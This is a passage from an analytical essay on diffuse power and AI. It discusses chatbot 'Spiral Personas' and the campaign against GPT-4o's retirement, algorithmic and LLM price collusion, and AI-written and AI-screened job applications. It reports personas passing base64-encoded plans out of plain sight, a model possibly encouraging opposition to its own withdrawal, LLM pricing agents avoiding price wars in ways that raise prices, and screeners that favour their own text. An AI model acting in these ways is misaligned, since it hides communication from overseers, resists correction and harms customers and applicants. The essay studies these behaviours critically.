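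The best evidence of a purpose is a conversation between two chatbots that Lopez decoded from base64, a simple code that most people can't read on sight. CivAI reproduces part of it, including a schedule of three posts a day on X and one on Reddit. But a model playing an awakened machine will produce the sort of plan such machines make in fiction, and people still had to do the posting. Lopez takes seriously the possibility that the behaviour was deliberate, but she thinks it more likely that most of it emerged without a plan.

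On that reading, the persona affects people without having power over them, because Abizadeh's welcome test requires an agent that favours the outcome, and the persona, like a chain letter, doesn't favour any outcome. OpenAI more clearly had power over how many people met a Spiral Persona, since it could change the model and replaced GPT-4o with one that escalated less. This holds even if OpenAI didn't know about these personas in April 2025.

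An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" found it unsettling that many of the messages in the campaign for GPT-4o's return were clearly written by the model, according to CivAI. (The same employee later wrote of hoping that GPT-4o "dies soon".) A chatbot will write a fluent complaint about anything for anyone who asks, so these messages don't by themselves show that a persona was using its fans to survive. Neither Lai nor Wu counted how many campaigners had a Spiral Persona, and many of the posts were about ordinary companionship, work or consumer choice.

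A model can become hard to withdraw even if it has no goals. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that regulators therefore have to act before attachment spreads. If they are right, a company that makes its chatbot more lovable will also find it harder to replace.

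The users had some power, but not much. In August 2025, they got GPT-4o back within days and kept it for about six months. Restoring an old option for paying customers probably cost OpenAI little. Barry measures power by how much opposition an actor can overcome. In February 2026, OpenAI was determined to retire the model, and users could not stop it even with more posts than ever. No single user could have delayed the retirement. Together they had a hashtag, petitions and a common demand, which is more than most chatbot users have, but they had no way to make decisions as a group.

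The campaigners also had little to threaten OpenAI with. Lai applies the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Many campaigners believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o, so they couldn't take it to a rival and had only voice left. Only about 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

Their complaints may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Those changes also reached people who had never used GPT-4o or heard of the campaign.

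## Pricing software that raises prices without an agreement

Economists and courts already use the word "power" for some effects that nobody has to intend. A seller has market power if it can profitably keep its price above its marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner proposed what became the usual measure:

(price − marginal cost) / price.

If a café sells coffee for $4 and each extra cup costs it $3, its markup is 25% of the price. If it can raise the price to $5 and keep enough customers, the markup is 40%. With dozens of identical cafés next door, competition would push the price towards $3 and the markup towards zero. The formula for this markup doesn't include the owner's intentions, and neither does the US Supreme Court's 1956 definition of monopoly power, "the power to control prices or exclude competition".

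A café owner with no competitors nearby holds market power himself, since he could charge less. If there are two cafés on the square, each can charge $5 only as long as the other does too. Owners who agree to do this form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. If they never discuss it, but each keeps his price high because he expects the other to respond to a price cut with his own, economists call this tacit collusion. The two owners then have market power together, although they have no way of making decisions together. Pricing software could produce the same result without the owners knowing.

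### What a price cut earns

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pricing software in the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales in each period are

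100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product, and the 100 only sets the scale. If each seller charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both end up at 1.47, the competitive price. A single company that owned both products would charge 1.92. Lerner's measure is 32% at the first price and 48% at the second. Even the competing sellers have some market power, because the products differ and some customers prefer one of them.

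The formula gives these profits per period:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.92** | 33.8 | 11.8 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 36.8 | 22.3 |

A seller earns more by charging 1.47 than the higher price, whatever the rival charges. If the two sellers competed only once, both would charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 each, though each would earn 33.8 if both charged the higher price. If they compete repeatedly, cutting the price to 1.47 can reduce a seller's total profit, because the seller gains 3 in the first period but loses 11.5 in every later period in which the rival also charges 1.47. High prices can therefore last without an agreement if each seller's pricing makes cuts unprofitable for the other.

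### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations (15 × 15). For each situation, the program kept a score for each price, or 3,375 scores in all. A score estimated the profit that would follow from charging that price, with later profit counting for less. The program usually charged the price with the highest score, but sometimes picked one at random to gather information, and did so less often over time.

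After each period, it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much the next period's profit counts compared with this one's. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old score is 600. If the program earns 34 and the best score in the new situation is 640, the new score is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (34 + 608), or about 606. The programmers did not instruct the programs to cooperate, and the programs could not communicate.

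To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated how much of the possible gain from collusion the programs achieved:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0% means full competition, and a gain of 100% means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination studied most closely, it was 85%, which in the market above means a profit of about 32 per period. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. People in laboratory experiments often collude tacitly in pairs but seldom in groups of four, although some later experiments found groups that did.

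To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Economists call this response a punishment, though it is only a pattern in a table of scores. The forced cut was almost never profitable, and on average it reduced the profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4%.

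The high prices in Calvano and colleagues' simulation depended on punishment, rather than being a sign that the programs had learned badly. In an earlier simulation, computer scientists had found high prices even among programs that had no memory of their rivals' actions and so couldn't punish anyone. When Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory, the profit gain was small. When they reduced δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, the gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could have arisen because the exact competitive price wasn't among the 15 choices.

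A more serious objection is that the programs learned very slowly. With average settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or roughly eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Training the software in a simulation first would help only partly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, but that still took tens of thousands of periods, and few sellers would wait that long.

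### Language models as price setters

A language model is already trained before it starts setting prices. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 periods, each setting prices for one seller. Before each decision, a copy received its costs, both sellers' prices and its own results from up to 100 earlier periods, and its own earlier notes. Its main instruction was to maximise the user's long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or price wars, or that the competitor was also a computer.

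The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, one repeating that profit was the main goal and the other mentioning that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first version, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain works out at about 55%. A shopkeeper could easily choose between these versions without realising that the choice affects what customers pay.

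Of the 239 sentences in GPT-4's notes that mentioned price wars, 221 were about avoiding one. To find out whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model choose again. It charged about 0.04 more than before. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about as much. So the notes affect prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

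The evidence of punishment is also weaker than in the Q-learning simulations. With the first version of the instructions, when one seller's price changed by 1, the other's next price moved by only about 0.10 in the same direction. If that held for large cuts, a seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there would eventually bring its rival's price down by about 0.05, and would then earn about 39 per period instead of 34. The average may hide stronger responses to large cuts, but it's possible that GPT-4 kept prices high partly because it failed to find a lower, more profitable price. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly enough to cover this, while Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for prices that punishment sustains, although customers pay the same in either case.

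In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, a profit gain of about 43%. The tendency was therefore still present after two years of progress, although GPT-4 came much closer to monopoly profits with the same instructions. In other work, they found it to varying degrees in models from Anthropic and Google.

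Researchers have since looked at more complicated markets. *Algorithmic Collusion* cites a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways of communicating and used them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment where sellers run by language models divided several markets among themselves without exchanging messages. It also summarises work by Affonso (2026), in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploit the biases of buyers' AI shopping assistants.

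All these simulated markets are simple, and two sellers facing fixed demand have an easier task than an airline. But according to Fish and colleagues, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

The users of such tools may not know that this could happen. Fish and colleagues imagine a cautious merchant who asks the chatbot whether it will lead him to collude with other sellers. When they asked ChatGPT this in October 2024, it replied that it would not. Several merchants could receive the same assurance and still all end up charging high prices, "despite all merchants having acted in good faith".

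### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, which gives researchers excellent data and lets a station's software track competitors' prices.

Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in an article with the same title. For each station, the team looked for the week in which its behaviour changed most sharply on each of four measures:

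- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to local weather.

The team counted a station as a user if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software might have differed from the others in ways that affect profits, such as having a more ambitious manager. The team therefore relied on differences in adoption between brands. If many of a brand's stations adopted the software, its headquarters had probably encouraged them to, whatever their managers were like. Using this method, the team estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15%.

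Stations without local competitors saw no increase. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. In Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft, which looked at pairs of stations, the increase was 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. It began about a year after both stations adopted the software, as one would expect if the software needed time to learn. Once both used it, each station was more likely to match the other's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase.

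These figures changed as the team revised its methods. The increase when both stations in a pair adopted the software was 28% in Assad's 2020 draft and 38% in the next. The 2021 draft used three measures of behaviour and classified about 30% of stations as users. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the pattern, which was the same in every version.

A station's behaviour can change for reasons other than adopting the software. Requiring two changes within four weeks makes coincidence less likely, and so does the clustering of changes around the software's arrival. But a brand might have introduced a new pricing policy along with the software, and that policy alone could have raised margins. A second method in the 2021 draft partly addresses this problem. It uses the quality of local broadband to predict which stations would adopt the software, and it gave similar, somewhat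 larger estimates.

Better forecasts of demand could also raise margins without any collusion, but then stations with no competitors should have gained too. It is harder to rule out that the software never learned to collude and made price cuts pointless just by matching them quickly. So the study gives stronger evidence that the software weakened competition than of how it did so. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company involved.

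If margins rise only when both stations adopt the software, either owner could have prevented the increase by keeping the old system. Their position is very different from that of one chatbot user among a million. Each owner passes Lukes's test, because each could have acted otherwise and made a significant difference to local drivers. Each also welcomes the higher margin, as Abizadeh's account of structural power requires.

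The station owners probably didn't know when they bought the software that it could raise prices without an agreement. An owner can't easily tell what software the station across the road uses, and the extra profit may look like the improvement the salesman promised. After a year or two, he could find out by comparing his prices with those in other towns. He could then charge less, though his neighbour's software would probably match the cut and both would earn less. The term "market power" applies here even though nobody intends the result, but it still requires sellers who could charge less.

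### The vendor between the landlords

Calvano's programs learned separately, each from its own results and from prices everybody could see. Software can also connect competitors through a shared vendor that collects private data from all of them and uses it to advise each one. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub.

American renters accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of being such a hub. By 2023 there were more than 20 lawsuits. According to Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), three law firms on the renters' side, the renters claimed that RealPage and the landlords conspired to inflate rents and exchanged sensitive information about prices and leases. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh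 and Durham areas.

The main settlements so far are these:

| Parties | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, and several states (2025) | Greystar pays $7 million and agrees not to set rents with RealPage |
| RealPage and the US Justice Department (May 2026) | RealPage stops using landlords' confidential data to help others set rents |
| Renters and the companies they sued (October 2026) | The companies pay $359,925,000 and change their business practices |

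The terms of the first two come from WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The Justice Department's November 2025 announcement described a somewhat looser restriction, under which RealPage may still train its models on landlords' private data once the data is at least 12 months old. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reported the approval of the third.

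None of this establishes that the software raised rents. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing in its deal with the Justice Department, and the companies that settled with the renters deny any wrongdoing. The court "has not decided who is right or wrong", according to the renters' settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A legal expert quoted by Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* called the result "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

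Even so, it is much easier here than in the German case to say who could have acted otherwise. A vendor that collects landlords' private data resembles the organiser who has a list of every rioter's threshold. The vendor knows which competitors it connects and designs the product that advises them. If the renters' allegations are true, RealPage had agential power over rents whether or not it wanted them to rise. The landlords had some too, since they chose to supply their data and could usually reject a recommendation. A landlord who never used RealPage, but could charge more because the neighbours did, would have had only systematic luck.

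A shared vendor also gives the authorities a single company to act against. One court order to RealPage changes the advice that thousands of landlords receive. In Germany, a regulator would first have to find out which petrol stations use which software. Clark and Ershov recommend a census to establish this, because they couldn't observe whether neighbouring stations used the same program. According to Harrington (2024), software from a2i Systems was widely used in Germany. The stations may therefore have shared a vendor too, though that wouldn't show that the vendor pooled their private data.

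Competitors who ask the same chatbot for prices fall between these cases. The provider doesn't have to pass one seller's data to another, and Fish and colleagues prevented this in their experiment. But the same company trained the model that sets both prices, so any tendency the model has to avoid price wars affects both sellers. The provider can reduce that tendency for all its customers at once, and it has had warning of the problem since the experiments were published.

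Besides restricting private data, the Justice Department's settlement requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between users, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. But software can also respond to public prices, and landlords advertise many of their rents. The programs in both sets of simulations reached high prices after seeing only their competitors' prices and their own results. If the same happens in housing, rents could stay high even after RealPage makes these changes.

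### Laws that look for an agreement

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Companies that agree on a price and use software to enforce it break this law, just as they would without the software. Calvano and colleagues pointed out in an article on competition policy that some uses of algorithms to collude raise no new legal issue. But according to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software on its own initiative breaks no competition law in most countries, even if prices rise because its competitors do the same.

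There are good reasons to require an agreement. High prices can come from high costs or strong demand, and courts can't directly observe why a manager didn't cut his price. A record of competitors talking to each other is much better evidence of collusion. The behaviour that sustains tacit collusion can also look exactly like competition. When a petrol station matches its neighbour's price cut within minutes, drivers benefit, unless it matches cuts so reliably that the neighbour stops making them.

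Software can provide evidence that managers can't. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a company's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its industry. Clark and Ershov propose that regulators run such tests before companies use the software, and flag programs that punish price cuts. This would work best for a program with fixed rules. With a language model, the result can depend on a sentence in the instructions, so a seller could pass the test with one set of instructions and then switch to another without meaning any harm.

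Officials have started to put more of the burden on the companies. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of collusion by algorithms emerged, companies in prohibited cases might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. It also suggested considering liability for the outside firms that supply the expertise.

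California and New York changed their laws in October 2025. California's law applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that at least two parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits businesses from using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from pressuring another business to adopt the prices it recommends. Complaints in California also no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out companies having set their prices independently, which are hard to obtain before a company has handed over its documents. New York's law covers only housing, and bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines several landlords' data.

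Both laws fit cases like RealPage, where a shared product links the competitors. They would do little about two petrol stations that bought different programs from different companies and never shared private information, because a court would find no agreement and no common algorithm. If the court ordered the stations to stop matching each other's price cuts, drivers might pay more. Iris Marion Young might still say that the owners share a political responsibility for what drivers pay.

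## Job applications written and screened by AI

A job applicant can now have a chatbot tailor a cover letter to a vacancy in seconds, so she can apply for many more jobs. An employer who receives hundreds of these letters has good reason to sort them with software. Applicants who suspect that software will reject most of their applications then have reason to send even more, and to tailor them to the software. Each side responds sensibly to the other, but applicants end up with more rivals for every job and employers with more letters to sort.

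*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found signs of this on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small digital jobs. The average coding job in its data attracted 29 applications before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 63 afterwards. Each application's chance of success fell by 55%, so a worker had to send about 2.2 applications to win as much work as one had won before. AI was probably not the only cause, because the second period had 46% more applicants and 17% fewer jobs, while the average applicant sent only 23% more applications.

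Many employers use AI too. More than 80% of American employers use it for recruiting or screening, according to court filings cited in Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). That figure includes any use at all, so it doesn't show how often a model decides who gets an interview. These figures also don't show how far each side's use of AI caused the other's.

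### What neither side can see

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some paying members a tool that writes an application from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't directly see who used it. They may suspect that a polished letter came from a machine, but a careful applicant could have written the same letter without the tool.

Applicants usually don't know whether a person or a model will read their letter, or which model. Someone who gets ten rejections therefore can't tell whether ten recruiters considered her or the same model screened her out each time. An employer knows which product it bought, but may not know how the product ranks people or which other employers rely on it.

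### What a cover letter used to show

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can be informative just because it takes effort. If capable workers find it easier to write a letter about a particular job, they will write better letters, and employers can use the letters to find them, even if the letters contain no useful facts. The letters stop working as a signal once everybody can produce a good one without effort.

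To test whether this had happened, Galdin and Silbert collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The website recorded when each worker first opened a job post and when she applied, so the researchers could estimate how long she spent on the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

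They then had a language model grade the letters. It gave each letter 0, 1 or 2 points on nine questions. Five asked whether the worker had tailored the letter to the job, for example by showing that she had read the details. The other four concerned general qualities such as grammar and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double:

score = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points).

Scores run from 0 to 18. A letter with all 10 tailoring points and 4 general points scores 15.4. If the worker had sent almost the same text to another employer, the researchers removed the tailoring points, which would lower this letter's score to 2.6.

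They measured the value of a good letter by estimating how much a worker would have to cut her price to gain the same advantage. They compared applications for the same job and accounted for price, reputation, country and time of arrival. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better was worth as much as a price cut of about $26. From late March to July 2024, it was worth $15.

Employers had good reason to give the letters less weight. Before ChatGPT, hired workers with higher-scoring letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Scores later varied even more, but by 2024 they no longer predicted this. Letters from the website's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on letters written with the tool tended to get lower scores.

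### Who gets the job without the signal

Galdin and Silbert also modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. Workers in the simulation could compete only on price and on their visible records. The table shows how much the rate at which employers hired them changed. "Cost" here means what the worker gives up to do the job, such as time.

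| Workers | Change in hiring rate |
|---|---|
| Top fifth by ability | −19% |
| Top fifth by ability, lowest fifth by cost | −15% |
| Top fifth by ability, highest fifth by cost | −24% |
| Bottom fifth by ability | +14% |
| Bottom fifth by ability, lowest fifth by cost | +14% |
| Bottom fifth by ability, highest fifth by cost | +39% |

More capable workers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't easily win jobs by charging less. Their profiles didn't help much either, since visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, and employers filled 1.5% fewer jobs. Employers were no worse off overall, because lower wages made up for hiring less capable workers.

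The researchers couldn't observe ability directly, so they inferred it from workers' prices and effort, assuming that capable workers find it easier to put effort into an application. The simulation also removes the signal completely, but employers in 2024 still gave some weight to a better letter, so the actual change by then was probably smaller.

Cui, Dias and Ye also studied Freelancer.com in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025). They agree that letters have become less informative, but they found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. Their result conflicts with the predicted fall in wages but not with the change in who gets hired, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people. They warn that less informative letters could do more harm in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals.

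### Models that prefer their own prose

Even if human employers stop rewarding polished letters, applicants may still need AI to score well with screening software. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. They then tested whether models favoured their own versions when choosing between résumés.

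Most of the models strongly preferred their own text to the human original. After controlling for quality, Xu and colleagues measured a bias of 67% to 82% for the major models, where zero would mean no preference. The results were more mixed when a model compared its own text with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own text over Llama 3.3's with a bias of 69% and over GPT-4o's with a bias of 28%, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own text over that of other models. GPT-4o may therefore favor machine-written résumés regardless of which model wrote them.

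In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

Quality is hard to hold constant, since a rewritten résumé may simply be clearer. But the bias against human text shrank when the researchers told the models to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its content, and when they combined a model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These methods reduced the bias by 17% to 63%, so at least part of it was probably unrelated to quality. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

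An applicant who doesn't know whether a person or a model will read her résumé has good reason to use AI to write it. AI may help her little with a human reader, but it could help her a lot with a model. Whether she picks the model the employer uses is mostly luck.

### Ten rejections from one judgement

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same judgement, it is one in five. She would receive two wrong rejections on average in both cases, and an inspector who checked any single employer would find the same error rate.

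The table shows what happens in between, if the ten employers share a smaller number of independent judgements.

| Independent judgements | Chance that all ten employers wrongly reject her |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% |

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when everybody fails the same person. They measure how much more often this happens than chance would predict:

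observed rate of systemic failure / product of the individual failure rates.

The ratio is 1 if the ten employers' errors are independent and about two million if they all rely on one judgement. In tests on three datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. Systems built on the same underlying model sometimes did not, depending on how developers had adapted it.

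Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent judgements. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

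Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated employers who each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using various models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, so rejecting them was not necessarily a mistake.

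In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked at where such agreement comes from. They asked ten models from ten providers to choose between two fictional applicants at a time, both before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The share of applicants that at least nine of the ten models usually rejected was 5.6% before this training and 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about things other than race, gender and age, probably who was better qualified, which is what employers want.

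But the trained models also treated older people worse. They shut out 20.1% of applicants whose graduation dates suggested they were 45 or older, compared with 14.5% of those who seemed to be 35 or younger. Bone and colleagues used models small enough to run on one chip, and commercial screening products may do better or worse.

### Employers can lose too

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse hires even if the algorithm is more accurate than the firms' own recruiters. In their model, two firms rank the same applicants using either their own recruiters, who make independent mistakes, or a shared algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked applicant still available.

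Suppose, for example, that there are three applicants and only one is worth hiring. If a recruiter's ranking becomes half as likely with each pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order, a recruiter puts the best applicant first 57% of the time. If the factor for the algorithm is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the algorithm does so 61% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant.

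| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its recruiter** | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 43.9% chance of hiring the best applicant, slightly lower than the 44.2% if both used their own recruiters. When the algorithm ranks the best applicant last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second recruiter might notice someone the first had missed.

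Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, whatever the recruiters' accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will put the firms in this position if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each list's first applicant must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better if its rival's ranking is less accurate.

The loss in this example is under 1%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. But average welfare can stay high even if the same few people lose out every time.

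Some applicants gain from monoculture. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, applicants who found jobs liked them better when all employers used the same model, because the most popular applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending more applications also helped less when employers shared a model. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely if employers chose at random. An applicant who knew that employers shared a model might send fewer applications, but she has no way of knowing which models they use.

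### Human recruiters share biases too

The one-in-ten-million figure makes the old system look better than it was, because recruiters' errors were never independent. Recruiters had similar ideas about what a good résumé looks like, and many had the same prejudices. Suppose one suitable applicant in ten has a long career gap, and each recruiter rejects these applicants with probability 0.9 and other suitable applicants with probability of about 0.12, which keeps the average at 0.2. Even if the recruiters never talk to one another, all ten reject about 3.5% of suitable applicants.

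Still, human bias varies between employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study by Patrick Kline and others in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. A Black applicant could expect fairer treatment at some firms. If all the firms switched to one model, she might face less bias on average, but the model could reject her at every one of them.

For a fair comparison, researchers could send the same applications to recruiters at many firms and to the software those firms use, then calculate Bommasani and colleagues' ratio for the recruiters and for the software. They would also need to know which applicants were suitable, perhaps by using the records of people who had already done similar jobs well. Kim and colleagues had people rate 450 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, but treated those ratings as the correct answers, so their study can't show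 how often recruiters make the same mistake.

Vendors of screening software may already have some of the data, because the same people apply to many employers through it. A vendor could check how many of the applicants it ranks low for one employer also rank low for every other employer they applied to through its software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and all of them rejected him. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend, and that he began to suspect no human had read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

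His main argument is disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The plaintiffs say Workday's software relies on indirect signs such as employment gaps, which may count against people who have been ill. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes Workday's reply that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The company also says its software looks only at qualifications.

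In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and ruled that Workday was not an employment agency. But she let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make it liable as an employer. On 22 June 2026, she rejected most of another attempt to have the case dismissed. She allowed claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law to go ahead, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

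California's law may apply even to people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs allege that the software's scores and rejections came from Workday's operations in California, and the judge found this allegation sufficient at this stage.

The rulings mean that a vendor can't get such a case dismissed just by pointing out that its customers make the final decision, but they don't establish that Workday discriminated against anyone. That seems reasonable, because a customer has little control if it never looks at the applicants the software ranks last. If the plaintiffs win, vendors will have a strong reason to test for discrimination across all their customers, which no single employer can do.

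Such a victory would not help every applicant who is shut out. The law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, age and disability, but it does not in itself prohibit a preference for machine-written prose. An applicant who writes her own résumé would have to show that the preference disadvantages a protected group, for example because older people use AI less.

### An applicant who writes her own letters

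Suppose a capable programmer applies for jobs without using AI and gets no offers. Any employer she applied to could have ended her search by hiring her, so each had some power over her under both Lukes's test and Gilabert's. But none of them knew how capable she was, because her careful letter looked like dozens of others and the screening model may have ranked it below them.

No employer could make such letters informative again. They used to be informative because thousands of applicants had to spend time writing them. An employer can ask for letters written without AI, but it can't check whether they were. It could instead look for a new signal, such as the short trial periods that Galdin and Silbert suggest. A trial would help the programmer if she got one, but an employer with 63 applicants can't try them all.

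Freelancer.com had more control than any employer, but it couldn't have preserved the old signal either. Employers began to pay less attention to letters soon after ChatGPT came out, months before the website introduced its own writing tool. Freelancer.com could tell employers which applications its tool wrote, but only 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release used the tool, and workers could avoid being identified by using another chatbot.

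The loss of the signal is therefore an aggregate outcome that no agent could have prevented alone. Lukes would call it a structural constraint. Hayward would count it as power if it was significant and unequal and people could remedy it together. The screening is different, because a vendor could test its model for a bias against human writing and reduce that bias for all its customers at once. If many employers follow the vendor's rankings, the vendor has agential power over whether any of them reads the programmer's letter.

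She could also give in and use a chatbot. That would probably get her more interviews where a model screens applications, and applicants who still write their own letters would face another competitor with a polished letter.

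## Writing and research that grow more alike

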